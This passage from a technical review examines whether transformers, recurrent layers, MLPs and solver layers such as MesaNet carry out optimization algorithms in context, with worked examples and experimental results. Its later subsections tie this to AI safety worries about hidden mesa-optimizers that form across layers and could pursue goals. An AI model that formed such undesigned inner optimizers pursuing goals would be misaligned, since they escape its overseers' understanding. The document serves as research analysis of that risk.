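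In the worked example from the first section, a token holds two input entries and one answer, so two neurons are enough to sum the products. These sums are (2, 0) after the first example and (5, 3) after the second. The query (0, 1) comes with a blank answer, which adds nothing to the sums, and two more neurons hold the query itself. The output gate then computes 5 × 0 and 3 × 1. With a readout weight of 0.25, the layer predicts 0.75, the same value that one gradient step gives.

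In general, the construction needs d² + d neurons for tokens of dimension d. It needs far more weights, on the order of d⁴, because the output gate has to connect d² products to d² + d neurons. With d = 100, that is about 100 million weights, compared with 30,000 in a linear attention layer. Nearly all of the construction's weights are zero, but the network still has to contain them and training has to get them right. If the gate takes the query directly from the current token instead of from the state, the number of weights drops to the order of d³. Mamba has a gate of this kind, and so, less directly, does the LSTM.

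To see whether training would find this solution without an attention layer to imitate, Zucchet and colleagues trained the network on regression with 12 examples and three-dimensional inputs and answers. Its loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for one gradient step of the best possible size. Two different procedures could have similar losses, but this layer only adds and multiplies, so its effect on a single token is a polynomial in the token's entries, and the researchers could read off the coefficients. For gradient descent, the first output should be

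η(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)y₁

where the subscripts now number the entries of one token. The best step size η is 1/(12 + 3 − 0.2), or 0.0676. The trained network's three coefficients were 0.0681, 0.0682 and 0.0682, and all the others were negligible. The case for gradient descent is therefore about as strong here as it is for a single linear attention layer.

The network also needed far fewer neurons than the general construction, because most of the matrices' entries are zero for regression. When the researchers varied the network's size, its loss approached gradient descent's at around the number of neurons this sparse version requires. This makes the d⁴ scaling less of a concern, though nobody knows how far real attention layers would compress.

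The same kind of network can also learn a quite different algorithm, a lookup procedure that fits no model. In an associative recall task, the network was given eight pairs of symbols and then had to name the partner of one symbol. Linear attention would solve this by storing products, as before. The gated network instead reserved one neuron for each possible answer. When an answer appeared, its neuron stored a number standing for the input that came with it. At the end, the output gate computed the negative squared difference between the query's number and each stored number, which is zero for the right answer and negative for the rest. This solution needs many fewer neurons than attention's. When Zucchet and colleagues moved the gate so that it took the query from the current token, the network learned something close to linear attention. The algorithm a network learns can therefore depend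 on a small architectural detail, such as where a gate gets its input.

### The awkward case of the GRU

The GRU did best on regression of all the networks that Zucchet and colleagues tried, although it cannot express linear attention. The LSTM can, so it should have beaten the GRU if in-context learning depended on attention-like products, but training does not find the linear attention solution in the LSTM.

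Zucchet and colleagues tested several versions of the LRU, a linear recurrent layer that normally has a gate only at its output. As expected, the versions that imitated attention better also did better at regression, and adding a gate at the input greatly improved both abilities. This pattern does not hold across families of networks. With enough weights, the LSTM, the GRU and the LRU all beat one optimal gradient step, even on hidden rules with twice the variance of those in training. They must therefore be using a better procedure than one gradient step, but the researchers did not identify it. A GRU's gates depend on its previous state as well as on the new token, so it may compare each answer with what its state would have predicted. The simplified linear layer cannot do this, because what it writes depends only on the token.

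Results for older recurrent networks also vary with the task. Tong and Pehlevan note that Chan and colleagues (2022) found that LSTMs could not learn an in-context classification task under conditions where a transformer could, while Xie and colleagues (2021) found that LSTMs do learn in context on a synthetic language. The GRU's win on one small regression task refutes the claim that attention is required for in-context learning, but it doesn't show that GRUs are generally good at in-context learning.

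### Mamba and the label "online gradient descent"

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, prove what a simplified Mamba layer learns on the regression test. Each token holds an input xₜ and its answer yₜ. The layer keeps a separate state for every entry of the token, and the state for the answer grows at each step by yₜBₜ, up to a constant. Because Bₜ is a linear function of the token, training can make it carry xₜ, which turns the write into the product of answer and input. When the query arrives, Cₜ carries the query and multiplies it by what the state has accumulated. Seen through the readout, the state is a vector hₜ that follows

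hₜ = αhₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)β yₜxₜ

For training sequences with N examples, α is 2^(−1/N), and β is a constant that approaches 2 as N grows. The prediction is α times the product of the final h with the query.

Jiang and colleagues call this a variant of online gradient descent, since the layer updates h with one example at a time. They rewrite the rule to bring out the resemblance:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)(β yₜxₜ − hₜ₋₁)

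Online gradient descent on the regression problem would be

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + η(yₜ − wₜ₋₁·xₜ)xₜ

The bracket in this second rule is the prediction error, the difference between the answer and the current w's prediction. Mamba's rule has no such term. It shrinks the old state by a fixed factor and adds the answer times the input, regardless of what the old state would have predicted. Suppose the state already equals the true rule of the worked example, (2, 1), and the next example is (1, 1) with answer 3. The prediction is correct, so online gradient descent changes nothing. With α = 0.9 and β = 1, Mamba's rule moves the state from the correct value to (2.1, 1.2).

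The layer computes a discounted average of yₜxₜ. This can be called gradient descent, but on the squared distance between h and βyₜxₜ rather than on prediction error. It works as regression because, when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average of yₜxₜ is the hidden rule w. Under the same distribution, the average of (h·xₜ)xₜ is h, so Mamba's rule is online gradient descent with that term replaced by its average over the training data. Like the step sizes that attention layers learn, this shortcut relies on facts about the inputs that training has stored in the weights.

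The difference matters on sequences longer than those in training. Online gradient descent with a small enough step would converge to w. For a Mamba layer trained on 50 examples in four dimensions, the formula of Jiang and colleagues implies that the fitted rule is on average 0.91 times the true rule after 50 examples and 1.36 times after 100, and that it keeps growing towards 1.81 times.

Jiang and colleagues also contrast Mamba, whose weights depend on an example's position, with transformers, which weight all examples about equally. The difference is fairly small, because with their value of α the oldest example still counts about half as much as the newest. The prediction therefore resembles that of one ordinary gradient step over all the examples. The rule is linear attention with a constant forgetting factor, and the forgetting comes from an assumption of the proof rather than from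 training. Because the examples arrive in random order, equal weights would give a less noisy average, so a layer that could learn its own rate of forgetting would probably forget less.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model is one layer, without the convolution, the gates and the MLPs that surround it in practice.
- The rate of forgetting is fixed in advance and is the same for every token, which switches off part of the selection mechanism that distinguishes Mamba from S4.
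- The state has at least on the order of d² entries for inputs of dimension d, and N is at least of the order of d.
- Inputs and hidden rules follow standard normal distributions, the answers contain no noise, and training uses small steps on the exact average loss.

The proof is in one respect more realistic than many proofs for attention, which merge the key and query matrices or start from convenient weights. Jiang and colleagues start from random matrices and show that these matrices converge to the solution exponentially fast.

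Jiang and colleagues also prove that the trained layer's loss, half the average squared error, is at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N). Always answering zero gives a loss of d/2, so the bound is informative only when N is larger than 3(d + 1). In their simulations, with d = 4 and N = 50, the bound is 0.6, compared with a loss of 2 for answering zero. The measured loss stayed below the bound for every N from 4 to 80, though least squares would make no error from the fourth example on. They describe the bound as comparable to the one for transformers, but the comparison is with a single layer of attention.

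One argument is that S4 cannot learn in context because its output is always the same linear combination of the inputs, whatever the hidden rule. This is true of a single S4 layer, but not of a stack of layers with gates between them.

Other papers on state-space models describe different mechanisms. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) cites proofs that H3 and gated linear attention, two simplified relatives of Mamba, carry out preconditioned gradient descent with unequal weights on the examples when the models' training loss is at its minimum. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) studies nonlinear rules and adds an MLP after the Mamba layer. In that model, the gate applies a nonlinear function to the answers in the examples, so the layer no longer just averages yₜxₜ.

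*Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) rejects the comparison with gradient descent and interprets the state as an approximate belief about a hidden process that changes over time. This account adds little for regression, where the order of the examples carries no information, but it may be the more natural one for sequences with real dynamics. The paper contrasts it with a transformer that pools all past observations and ignores their order. This is a weak comparison, because the transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained on next-token prediction did learn how each vector leads to the next.

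### A recurrent layer designed for gradient descent

The gated networks of Zucchet and colleagues need a great many weights, and the proof for Mamba assumes that each input arrives in the same token as its answer. Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Recurrent State*, designed a recurrent layer, GRIL, that avoids both problems. Inputs and answers arrive as separate tokens, and the layer looks at three tokens at a time: an input, its answer and the next input. It can then compute

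Zₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + yₜxₜᵀ, with output uₜ = (η/t) Zₜxₜ₊₁

This is the prediction for the next input after one gradient step on the average loss over the first t examples. Because the state is a matrix, the layer needs on the order of f² weights, instead of f⁴, for inputs and answers of dimension f.

The three-token window pairs each input with its answer. The transformers of von Oswald and colleagues needed a softmax layer to do this, but the input and its answer are adjacent, so a mechanism that mixes adjacent tokens is enough. Mamba and several other recurrent models already contain such a mechanism, called a short convolution, and Tian and colleagues show that their window is closely related to this convolution.

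The design allows gradient descent but does not force it, since the layer has to learn which tokens in the window to multiply. Starting from random weights, the layer learned the intended solution. Its predictions, fitted parameters and errors on inputs of unfamiliar size matched those of one gradient step, and its weights looked like those of the construction. Removing either the windowed products or the multiplication by the query roughly doubled the loss. Several stacked layers matched several gradient steps. Each layer in the stack also stores the sum of xₜxₜᵀ, which it needs to compute the remaining errors of the previous layer's predictor.

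DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, two recurrent layers whose update does include a prediction error, reached a lower loss than GRIL on the same task. Tian and colleagues point out that a model that beats one gradient step must be doing something else, and they wanted a layer whose algorithm is known. They designed GRIL to collect all the examples before taking a step because updating after each one would make the result depend on their order, which shouldn't matter in regression. They also trained GRIL on ordinary text, where it predicted slightly less well than a Mamba-2 model of similar size, but they left open whether it still takes anything like gradient steps there.

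It is debatable how far GRIL counts as an alternative to attention, because with a window of one token it becomes linear attention. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an earlier version, from 2024, may have inherited its ability from the local attention it contained. Zucchet and colleagues' gated network also learned to reproduce linear attention, and the rule that Jiang and colleagues derive for Mamba is linear attention with forgetting. GRIL, the gated network and Mamba all add up products of answers and inputs and multiply the total by the query. They show that in-context gradient descent needs neither softmax nor a memory that grows with the sequence, but they do not show that it can work without the multiplications at the core of attention.

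### MLPs

MLPs have no built-in multiplications of this kind, so they are a harder test. Tong and Pehlevan trained MLPs, MLP-Mixers and transformers on noisy regression with eight-dimensional inputs and a new rule for every sequence. They compared networks trained with the same total compute. All three architectures came close to the error of ridge regression when given enough compute. Transformers did somewhat better with less compute, but the results overlapped a good deal.

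The architectures differed more on longer sequences. Beyond 26 examples, the plain MLPs failed to learn in context, and their error approached that of always answering zero. Mixers stayed close to optimal at every length. Transformers were mostly close to optimal too, but their results became less stable as the sequences grew. The MLPs probably failed because an MLP has separate weights for every position, so it has to learn separately for each example how to combine an input, its answer and the query. A Mixer applies the same small network to every token, so it can reuse what it has learned. If this explanation is right, sharing weights across positions matters more for long sequences than attention does.

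The plain MLPs did not have this problem in classification. The examples were points from 2,048 clusters, each with one of 32 labels, and the query came from a cluster that also appeared among the examples. The MLPs' loss hardly changed as the number of examples grew, while the Mixers' loss rose slightly. With little computation, the MLPs did slightly better than transformers.

MLPs did better still on three tasks that psychologists use to test reasoning about relations. In one, the network was given five points on a circle and had to pick the one closest to a sixth. After training on a circle of radius one, the MLP still did well on circles of other sizes, but the transformer quickly got worse. In another, the network had to pick out the one point among six that lay away from the rest. In training, the odd point was always displaced by the same distance. At larger distances, where the task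 should be easier, the MLP made no mistakes, while the transformer's accuracy fell. These tasks require comparing points, not fitting a model to them, so they are evidence about in-context learning more than about optimization.

Tong and Pehlevan trained all their networks on unlimited fresh data, which they think favours MLPs. They expect transformers to do better when data are scarce, and in their experiments transformers needed somewhat less variety in their training data than MLPs did to switch from memorising to in-context learning.

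Nobody has yet identified the algorithm inside these MLPs and Mixers. Their errors are close to those of ridge regression, but the same would be true of any procedure that approximates the best predictor well enough. It could be an iterative fit, a direct formula or a patchwork of approximations that works only on the training distribution. Later theory has not settled the question. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) derives bounds on the expected error of MLPs in in-context classification, but such bounds hold whatever computation the network performs. Recovering the implied w would be an easy first step, because the method Akyürek and colleagues used to do this for a transformer needs only the network's outputs for many queries. For now, the MLP results show that in-context learning does not require attention, but leave open whether inner optimization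 requires it.

### The argument from next-token prediction

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives a general argument, independent of architecture, for expecting in-context learning. When a network learns to predict the next token, its loss on a sequence is the sum of its losses at each position. The average loss at a position cannot be lower than the entropy of the token there given all earlier tokens, which is the uncertainty that remains once those tokens are known. A network with the lowest possible total loss must therefore reach this limit at every position. If the statistics of the data are the same throughout a sequence, extra context never increases the remaining uncertainty on average, and it usually reduces it. So the loss of a well-trained network falls as the context grows, which Riechers and colleagues call in-context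 learning.

How much a network learns in context then depends on the data. Earlier tosses in a sequence help predict the next one if each sequence comes from a different coin, but not if all sequences come from the same coin. For a large collection of coins with evenly spread biases, the best estimate of the probability of heads after k heads in ℓ tosses is (k + 1)/(ℓ + 2), so after three heads in four tosses it is 4/6. The excess uncertainty falls as 1/(2ℓ), so it halves when the number of tosses doubles.

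The researchers trained transformers on such data, and the loss closely followed the predicted curves, including an odd initial rise on fair coins. This happens because the first toss always makes a fair coin look biased, and the next few often do too. Internet text resembles the collection of coins in that each document has its own author, subject and style, which a reader can only infer from the document itself.

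The researchers also compared a two-layer transformer and a two-layer GRU with 16 hidden units. They trained both on sequences that mention either Mr. Dursley or Mr. Wonka, but never both, so a network can predict all the later names from the first. The two networks reached almost the same loss at every position, and both improved suddenly during training. In transformers, such a jump usually accompanies the formation of induction heads. Riechers and colleagues hold that a GRU cannot form these heads, so it must have learned another mechanism, which they have yet to identify.

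This comparison is easy for a recurrent network, which only has to remember which of two names it has seen. The coin task is not much harder, since the network only needs to count heads and tosses. Neither task tests whether a fixed-size state can hold enough information about a long and varied context.

The general argument also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. It doesn't address propensity, which is how close each architecture gets to that minimum and what resources it needs to get there. Nor does it identify the mechanism a network uses. It implies that any network at the minimum matches ridge regression's predictions on the regression test, but the network could arrive at them in many ways. By this definition, a network that only counts heads in a series of coin flips learns in context, though it optimizes nothing. Riechers and colleagues limit their claim to sequences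 like those in training. They expect that architectures may differ on unfamiliar sequences, and they cite evidence from Chan and colleagues that transformers may do considerably better on these than other common designs.

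## The view that the optimizer should be built into the layer

Both views so far treat an in-context optimizer as something that training may or may not produce. Other researchers build it into the network by choosing an objective and using an algorithm that minimises it as a layer. The network then runs this algorithm from the first training step, and training only determines which data the algorithm receives and how later layers use its output.

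### Sequence layers as regression solvers

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, argue that most modern sequence layers already fit this description, whatever their inventors had in mind. They start from associative recall, for example completing a second "Hakuna" with "Matata" after the phrase has appeared once. With keys as the cues and values as the things to retrieve, storing the pairs means finding a function m for which m(kᵢ) is close to vᵢ, and retrieving means applying m to a query. This is a regression problem with the loss

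½ Σᵢ cᵢ ‖vᵢ − m(kᵢ)‖²

The designer has to choose the weights cᵢ, the kind of function that m can be, and the algorithm that reduces the loss. The simplest choices are equal weights, a linear function m(k) = Wk and an exact solution, which together give least squares:

W = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Linear attention keeps the first factor and leaves out the inverse. In the worked example, the first factor is again (5, 3), and the matrix to invert has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying (5, 3) by the inverse gives the true rule, (2, 1). Without the inverse, and with a step size of one, the layer predicts 3 for the query instead of 1. The inverse corrects for overlap between the keys, so leaving it out gives the same result only if all keys have length one and are perpendicular.

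Wang and colleagues tested this on a recall task, using single layers with 64-dimensional keys. With 64 pairs to remember, linear attention recalled them all, however long the sequence. With 128 pairs, whose keys cannot all be at right angles in 64 dimensions, linear attention began to make mistakes, while a least-squares layer still recalled every pair.

Giving older pairs less weight, again without the inverse, produces gated linear attention and Mamba-2. If m is a small MLP that the layer trains by gradient descent during the forward pass, the result is a "test-time training" layer. Softmax attention, at least when keys and queries have length one, weights each pair by its closeness to the query and fits a constant, which is the kernel regression of the earlier sections.

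For some layers, the objective in this scheme is more a description than a fact. Linear attention is one step of gradient descent, starting from zero, on the squared error of all pairs. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) derives it instead as a series of steps on a different loss, −vₜ·Wkₜ, which is low when the output points in the same direction as the value and contains no prediction error. Both descriptions fit the layer equally well, so its behaviour cannot show which is correct. The objective is more informative when the update depends on the error, because such a layer stops changing once it fits the data.

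The scheme also affects how to interpret the experiments on linear attention. Wang and colleagues point out that a linear attention layer takes a gradient step by construction. On that reading, the models in the single-layer experiments learned which parts of a token to use as keys, values and queries, but did not learn gradient descent itself.

### The delta rule and the order of examples

DeltaNet, a layer from 2021, does correct errors. Its loss covers only the newest pair and equals ½‖vₜ − Wkₜ‖². The gradient of this loss with respect to W is −(vₜ − Wkₜ)kₜᵀ. A step of size βₜ against the gradient, starting from the previous W, gives

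Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

This is the delta rule, which engineers have used since 1960. It is the previous section's online gradient descent, written for a matrix. The layer computes βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies Wₜ₋₁ by a forgetting factor αₜ before making the correction. Wang and colleagues show that, after the values are rescaled, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on large W to the loss.

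When βₜ = 1/‖kₜ‖², the update changes W as little as possible while fitting the newest pair exactly. In optimization theory, this is Kaczmarz's method, from 1937. Many DeltaNet layers rescale their keys to length one, so they follow this method when βₜ = 1.

In the worked example, W is a list of two numbers, w, and starts at (0, 0). The first example, (1, 0) with answer 2, moves w to (2, 0). For the second example, (1, 1) with answer 3, this w predicts 2. The error is 1 and the step size is ½, so w moves to (2.5, 0.5) and predicts 0.5 for the query (0, 1). If the order is reversed, (1, 1) moves w to (1.5, 1.5). The example (1, 0) then has an error of 0.5, which moves w to (2, 1.5), and the prediction for the query is 1.5. The table compares these results with those of other layers. The Gated DeltaNet result uses the same step size and a forgetting factor of 0.9.

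| Layer | State after the newest pair | Given order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | 3 | 3 |
| DeltaNet | Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜWₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜWₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Least squares | (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹ | 1 | 1 |

The two examples determine the rule completely, but DeltaNet gets it wrong in both orders, with errors of equal size and opposite sign. Because the keys overlap, each correction fits the newest pair but disturbs the fit to the older one. In the given order, the final w gives 2.5 for the first example instead of 2, and the layer cannot correct this because it no longer has that example. If the keys were at right angles, no correction would disturb another and a single pass would be enough. If the sequence repeated the same two examples, the error would halve with every pass, and the prediction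 would go from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. A solver that processes each example once therefore gives an answer that depends partly on the order, even when the order carries no information.

In other data, order matters. Wang and colleagues ran several untrained layers on sequences of 256 vectors whose dynamics changed after the first quarter. One layer minimised a least-squares objective perfectly, but the objective was wrong for the task because it weighted all pairs equally. The layer kept fitting the old data, so its error stayed high after the change. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys did not resemble the new queries.

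### MesaNet

A layer can avoid depending on the order, and still keep a fixed-size memory, by solving the whole regression again at every token. Von Oswald and colleagues built the first such layer for language-style prediction, the mesa-layer, in their 2023 work on mesa-optimization in transformers. They meant it partly to test their hypothesis that trained transformers approximate least squares over many layers. If that is right, a layer that computes least squares directly should improve them. But the mesa-layer updated its inverse one token at a time, which wastes the parallel hardware used for training, and it became numerically unstable when combined with forgetting.

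MesaNet removes both problems. Each head of its layer minimises

½ Σᵢ cₜᵢ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + ½ Σⱼ λⱼ ‖wⱼ‖²

Here wⱼ is column j of W, and λⱼ is a penalty that training sets once for all inputs. The weight cₜᵢ is the write strength βᵢ of token i multiplied by all the forgetting factors γ since then. Without the weights, and with equal penalties, this is ridge regression. The layer keeps two matrices:

Gₜ = γₜGₜ₋₁ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ and Hₜ = γₜHₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜkₜᵀ

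The Mesa layer's output is Gₜ(Hₜ + Λ)⁻¹qₜ, where Gₜ is the state of gated linear attention, Hₜ records how the keys of the current sequence overlap, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the penalties. Together these determine the exact minimum over the whole past, even though the layer has discarded the individual key-value pairs. The layer computes its correction for the overlap between keys from the current sequence, whereas the linear attention layers that Ahn and colleagues studied stored a similar correction in their weights, based on the training data.

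Inverting a matrix at every token would take a lot of computation, so the layer instead solves (Hₜ + Λ)q* = qₜ for the vector q* and multiplies G by it. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess step by step, in directions calculated so that each new step does not undo the progress of earlier ones. On the worked example, with no forgetting and penalties of 1, MesaNet's rule gives a starting guess of (0, 0.5), which leads to a prediction of 1.5. The prediction is 0.67 after one step and 0.8, the exact ridge regression answer, after two. With d dimensions and exact arithmetic, the method needs at most d steps, and often far fewer. Von Oswald and colleagues chose it because its most computationally intensive part has the same form as gated linear attention, so they could reuse fast parallel code.

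The number of steps can vary with the input. The researchers trained the networks with 30 steps per token, then let the solver stop once its error fell below 10⁻⁴. The networks predicted text equally well with an average of about nine steps. In almost every layer, one or two heads had systems that became harder to solve as the sequence grew, while the other heads' systems stayed easy. These were often heads that forget very little. Softmax attention also does more computation on longer sequences, but the amount depends only on their length.

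For the comparison with other architectures, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks of about a billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text. The networks differed only in the layer that mixes information across tokens. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for four of the recurrent models and the transformer.

| Model | Recall from the context | Reasoning that needs long context | Unscrambling words, 100 examples given |
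|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 52.3 | 45.5 | 7.0 |
| MesaNet | 41.8 | 45.0 | 10.1 |
| DeltaNet | 40.5 | 43.9 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.5 | 44.8 | 8.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 4.2 |

MesaNet also matched the transformer in average perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, and scored slightly better than Gated DeltaNet, with 13.79 against 13.87 (lower is better). Most recurrent models predicted roughly the first 64 tokens of a text better than the transformer did. MesaNet kept its lead past 512 tokens, but the transformer was better after that. On a synthetic test of inferring an unfamiliar grammar from samples, MesaNet matched the transformer and beat the other recurrent models. It did worse than the transformer at translating from examples.

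An exact solver helps slightly. Gated DeltaNet trails the transformer by 12.7 points on recall, and MesaNet's solver recovers only about 2 of those points. The rest of the gap probably comes from the fixed-size memory, which has to store information before it is clear what later tokens will need. Softmax attention keeps all the earlier information, so it can select what is relevant when a later token is processed.

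### Step sizes, momentum and a second memory

Layers from 2026 mostly keep the delta rule, which takes little compute, and improve the optimizer around it. This work now matters in practice because large models such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 use linear attention variants (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *Integral DeltaNet*).

In DeltaNet, a single number βₜ scales the correction in every dimension of the key. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSDN*, give each dimension its own step size, collected in a vector dₜ:

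Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)(dₜ ⊙ kₜ)ᵀ

The layer also adjusts dₜ by gradient descent while it reads the sequence, so one optimizer tunes another inside the forward pass, and the designers specified both. After a write, the error left on the newest pair is the old error times 1 − βₜ Σⱼ dₜⱼkₜⱼ², and the updates to dₜ push this factor towards zero. The factor depends only on the keys and on βₜ, so the layer can compute all its step sizes before it updates the memory, which keeps training fast.

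With 340 million weights, OSDN raised average recall accuracy from DeltaNet's 0.150 to 0.198, though each model had only one training run. At 1.3 billion weights, Zhou and colleagues tested a variant that can also forget old step sizes. It did much better on its own objective, cutting the typical share of squared error left on the newest pair after a write from 0.432 to 0.265. Yet recall (0.266 against 0.260) and perplexity hardly changed. A possible reason is that fitting one pair better need not improve the memory. In the worked example, a step of 1/‖kₜ‖² leaves no error on the newest pair but still damages the older one.

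Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDN*, add momentum, a standard device in the training of neural networks. The layer keeps a second matrix Mₜ, a running sum of past gradients that slowly fades, and uses it in place of the newest gradient:

Mₜ = μₜMₜ₋₁ + ηₜ∇L, then Wₜ = αₜWₜ₋₁ − βₜMₜ

Here L is the delta rule's loss on the newest pair, evaluated at αₜWₜ₋₁, and the factors μₜ and ηₜ set how slowly the old gradients fade and how strongly the new one counts. Momentum reduces the effect of noisy tokens and lets older tokens influence the memory for longer. The paper's main contribution is an algorithm for training such a layer in parallel without letting later tokens affect the outputs for earlier ones. Its models, with 400 million and 1.3 billion weights, consistently outperformed transformers, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. However, momentum only repeats corrections that the layer computed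 when old examples arrived, even if those corrections are no longer needed.

Oh and colleagues describe a limit that no choice of solver can remove. Suppose a layer has to store three key-answer pairs, where the first key is the sum of the other two, k₁ = k₂ + k₃. The correct answer is No for k₁ and Yes for k₂ and k₃. Any single matrix W gives Wk₁ = Wk₂ + Wk₃, so if W favours Yes for both k₂ and k₃, it must also favour Yes for k₁. Oh and colleagues prove that Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet get at least one of the three wrong, whatever their gate settings. The same argument applies to MesaNet's exact solver, because the limit comes from restricting m to linear functions. Their layer adds a second matrix, a slow average of past versions of W, and reads from a mixture of the two that depends on the query. With suitable gates, it can answer all three correctly.

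### Whether a known solver rules out an unknown one

Building in the optimizer is appealing for safety because researchers don't have to search for a solver that is written in the code. In trained transformers, they have had to infer the algorithm from predictions, weights and probes. With a Mesa layer, they can print the keys, values, weights and penalties of every head for any input, solve the regression separately, and check that the layer gives the same answer. The objective is also local, in that it measures how well one matrix maps some vectors to others within one sequence and does not refer to the world outside the network.

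But the designers fix only the form of the objective. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves connect this to mesa-optimization, and write that training discovers the objectives "(though not the optimizers themselves)". Training sets the matrices that produce keys and values, which determine what each head fits to what. Their largest network has 28 layers with 12 heads each, so it performs 336 regressions for every token, on vectors to which nobody has assigned a meaning. Working out what one of these regressions is for may be no easier than working out what an attention head does.

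Training can also largely switch off the solver. When the penalties λⱼ are very large, (Hₜ + Λ)⁻¹ is almost the same for every input, and the layer behaves like gated linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues used this deliberately when training a small network to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. That task called for negative forgetting factors, which can leave the regression without a well-defined solution, so they kept the penalties at 49 or more. In their language models, the penalties had a lower limit but no upper one, so a head may have learned penalties large enough to largely disable its solver. Checking the trained values would show whether it had.

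The more serious concern is that another optimizer could form across layers, as has happened with linear attention. Each linear attention layer follows a simple, known rule, yet trained stacks of these layers learned GD++ or gradually built up an approximate inverse, and neither algorithm is visible in any single layer. A stack of exact solvers with MLPs in between could likewise combine its regressions into a procedure that nobody designed, such as one that fits nonlinear rules by passing the remaining errors from layer to layer.

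A built-in solver could also make a network less likely to learn an optimizer of its own. Training assembles an optimizer only if this lowers the loss, and the built-in solver may already provide some of that reduction. Von Oswald and colleagues note that a single mesa-layer computes a solution that their stacked gradient steps would need infinitely many linear attention layers to reach. On linear regression, adding a learned solver would therefore bring no further improvement. This argument applies only to problems that the built-in solver can handle, so it gives no reason to think that a network won't learn search or planning.

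No available experiment directly tests this question, though some come close. In their 2023 work, von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer networks in which a softmax attention layer fed a mesa-layer. As in standard transformers, the first layer learned to prepare the solver's data by pairing neighbouring tokens. The layers therefore divided the work, but only one of them was a solver, so the experiment could not show whether several solvers would combine. Wang and colleagues' recall experiments also used a single layer, and the analysis of MesaNet's solver examined each head's linear system separately. A direct test would train a stack of Mesa layers on rules that no single linear fit can capture, then probe the later layers for quantities that only a joint algorithm would use, such as the errors left over from an earlier layer's fit.

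## The view that these procedures are not the optimization to worry about

The views so far all count fitting a regression during the forward pass as inner optimization. Sceptics object on three grounds. Language models trained on ordinary text may not fit regressions this way. If they do something similar, Bayesian prediction or recognizing a familiar task may describe it just as well. Even a network that runs gradient descent on a regression loss may have little in common with the systems that worried Hubinger and colleagues, which would search for plans that serve a goal.

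### Whether pretrained language models do the same

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) applies the distinction between capability and propensity to language models. Some transformer weights perform gradient descent in context, but their existence does not show that training on natural text produces them.

Shen and colleagues tested this by giving the same examples to LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, in two ways. They either put one to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned the model on them (continued its training by gradient descent, for 200 passes) and then prompted it with only the question. On four text classification datasets, the two versions differed clearly in accuracy and in their ten most likely tokens. Their top-ten lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples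 in a different order. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of only 36% to 49%, and it took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which is comparable to prompting with a few examples.

This is good evidence against Dai and colleagues' 2023 claim that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it. It is weaker evidence against an in-context optimizer, because the optimizers in toy transformers adjust a small linear model in the activations, while fine-tuning adjusts the network itself. Shen and colleagues also found similar gaps when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer. But they had to guess which part of the network might hold the inner model, and they still minimised the language model's own loss, not a regression loss on internal vectors.

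Their other main argument is that in-context learning depends more on the order of examples than gradient descent does. Ordinary gradient descent on a batch ignores order, but LLaMa's predictions varied a good deal across ten orderings of the same eight examples, and more than those of models fine-tuned with order-sensitive variants of gradient descent. However, an in-context optimizer may also depend on order, as the delta rule does. Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models became less sensitive to order as training continued, so their 200 passes probably removed an effect that a single pass would have left.

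They also point out that at LLaMa's size, the handmade weights of von Oswald and colleagues would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and that real weights are far less sparse. This argument is not decisive, because rotating a linear attention layer's coordinates would fill in most of the zeros without changing the function the layer computes.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues had compared the changes that prompting and fine-tuning make to a model's attention outputs. Dai and colleagues rescaled every output vector to length one before subtracting the output without examples, so this shared starting vector no longer cancelled. As a result, two random, unrelated changes can have a similarity of 0.25 instead of 0.

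Deutch and colleagues corrected the measure and added a control, an untrained transformer, which cannot have learned to optimize anything. The table shows how similar the changes from prompting and fine-tuning are on five datasets, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

| Dataset | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention weights, trained | Attention weights, untrained |
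|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
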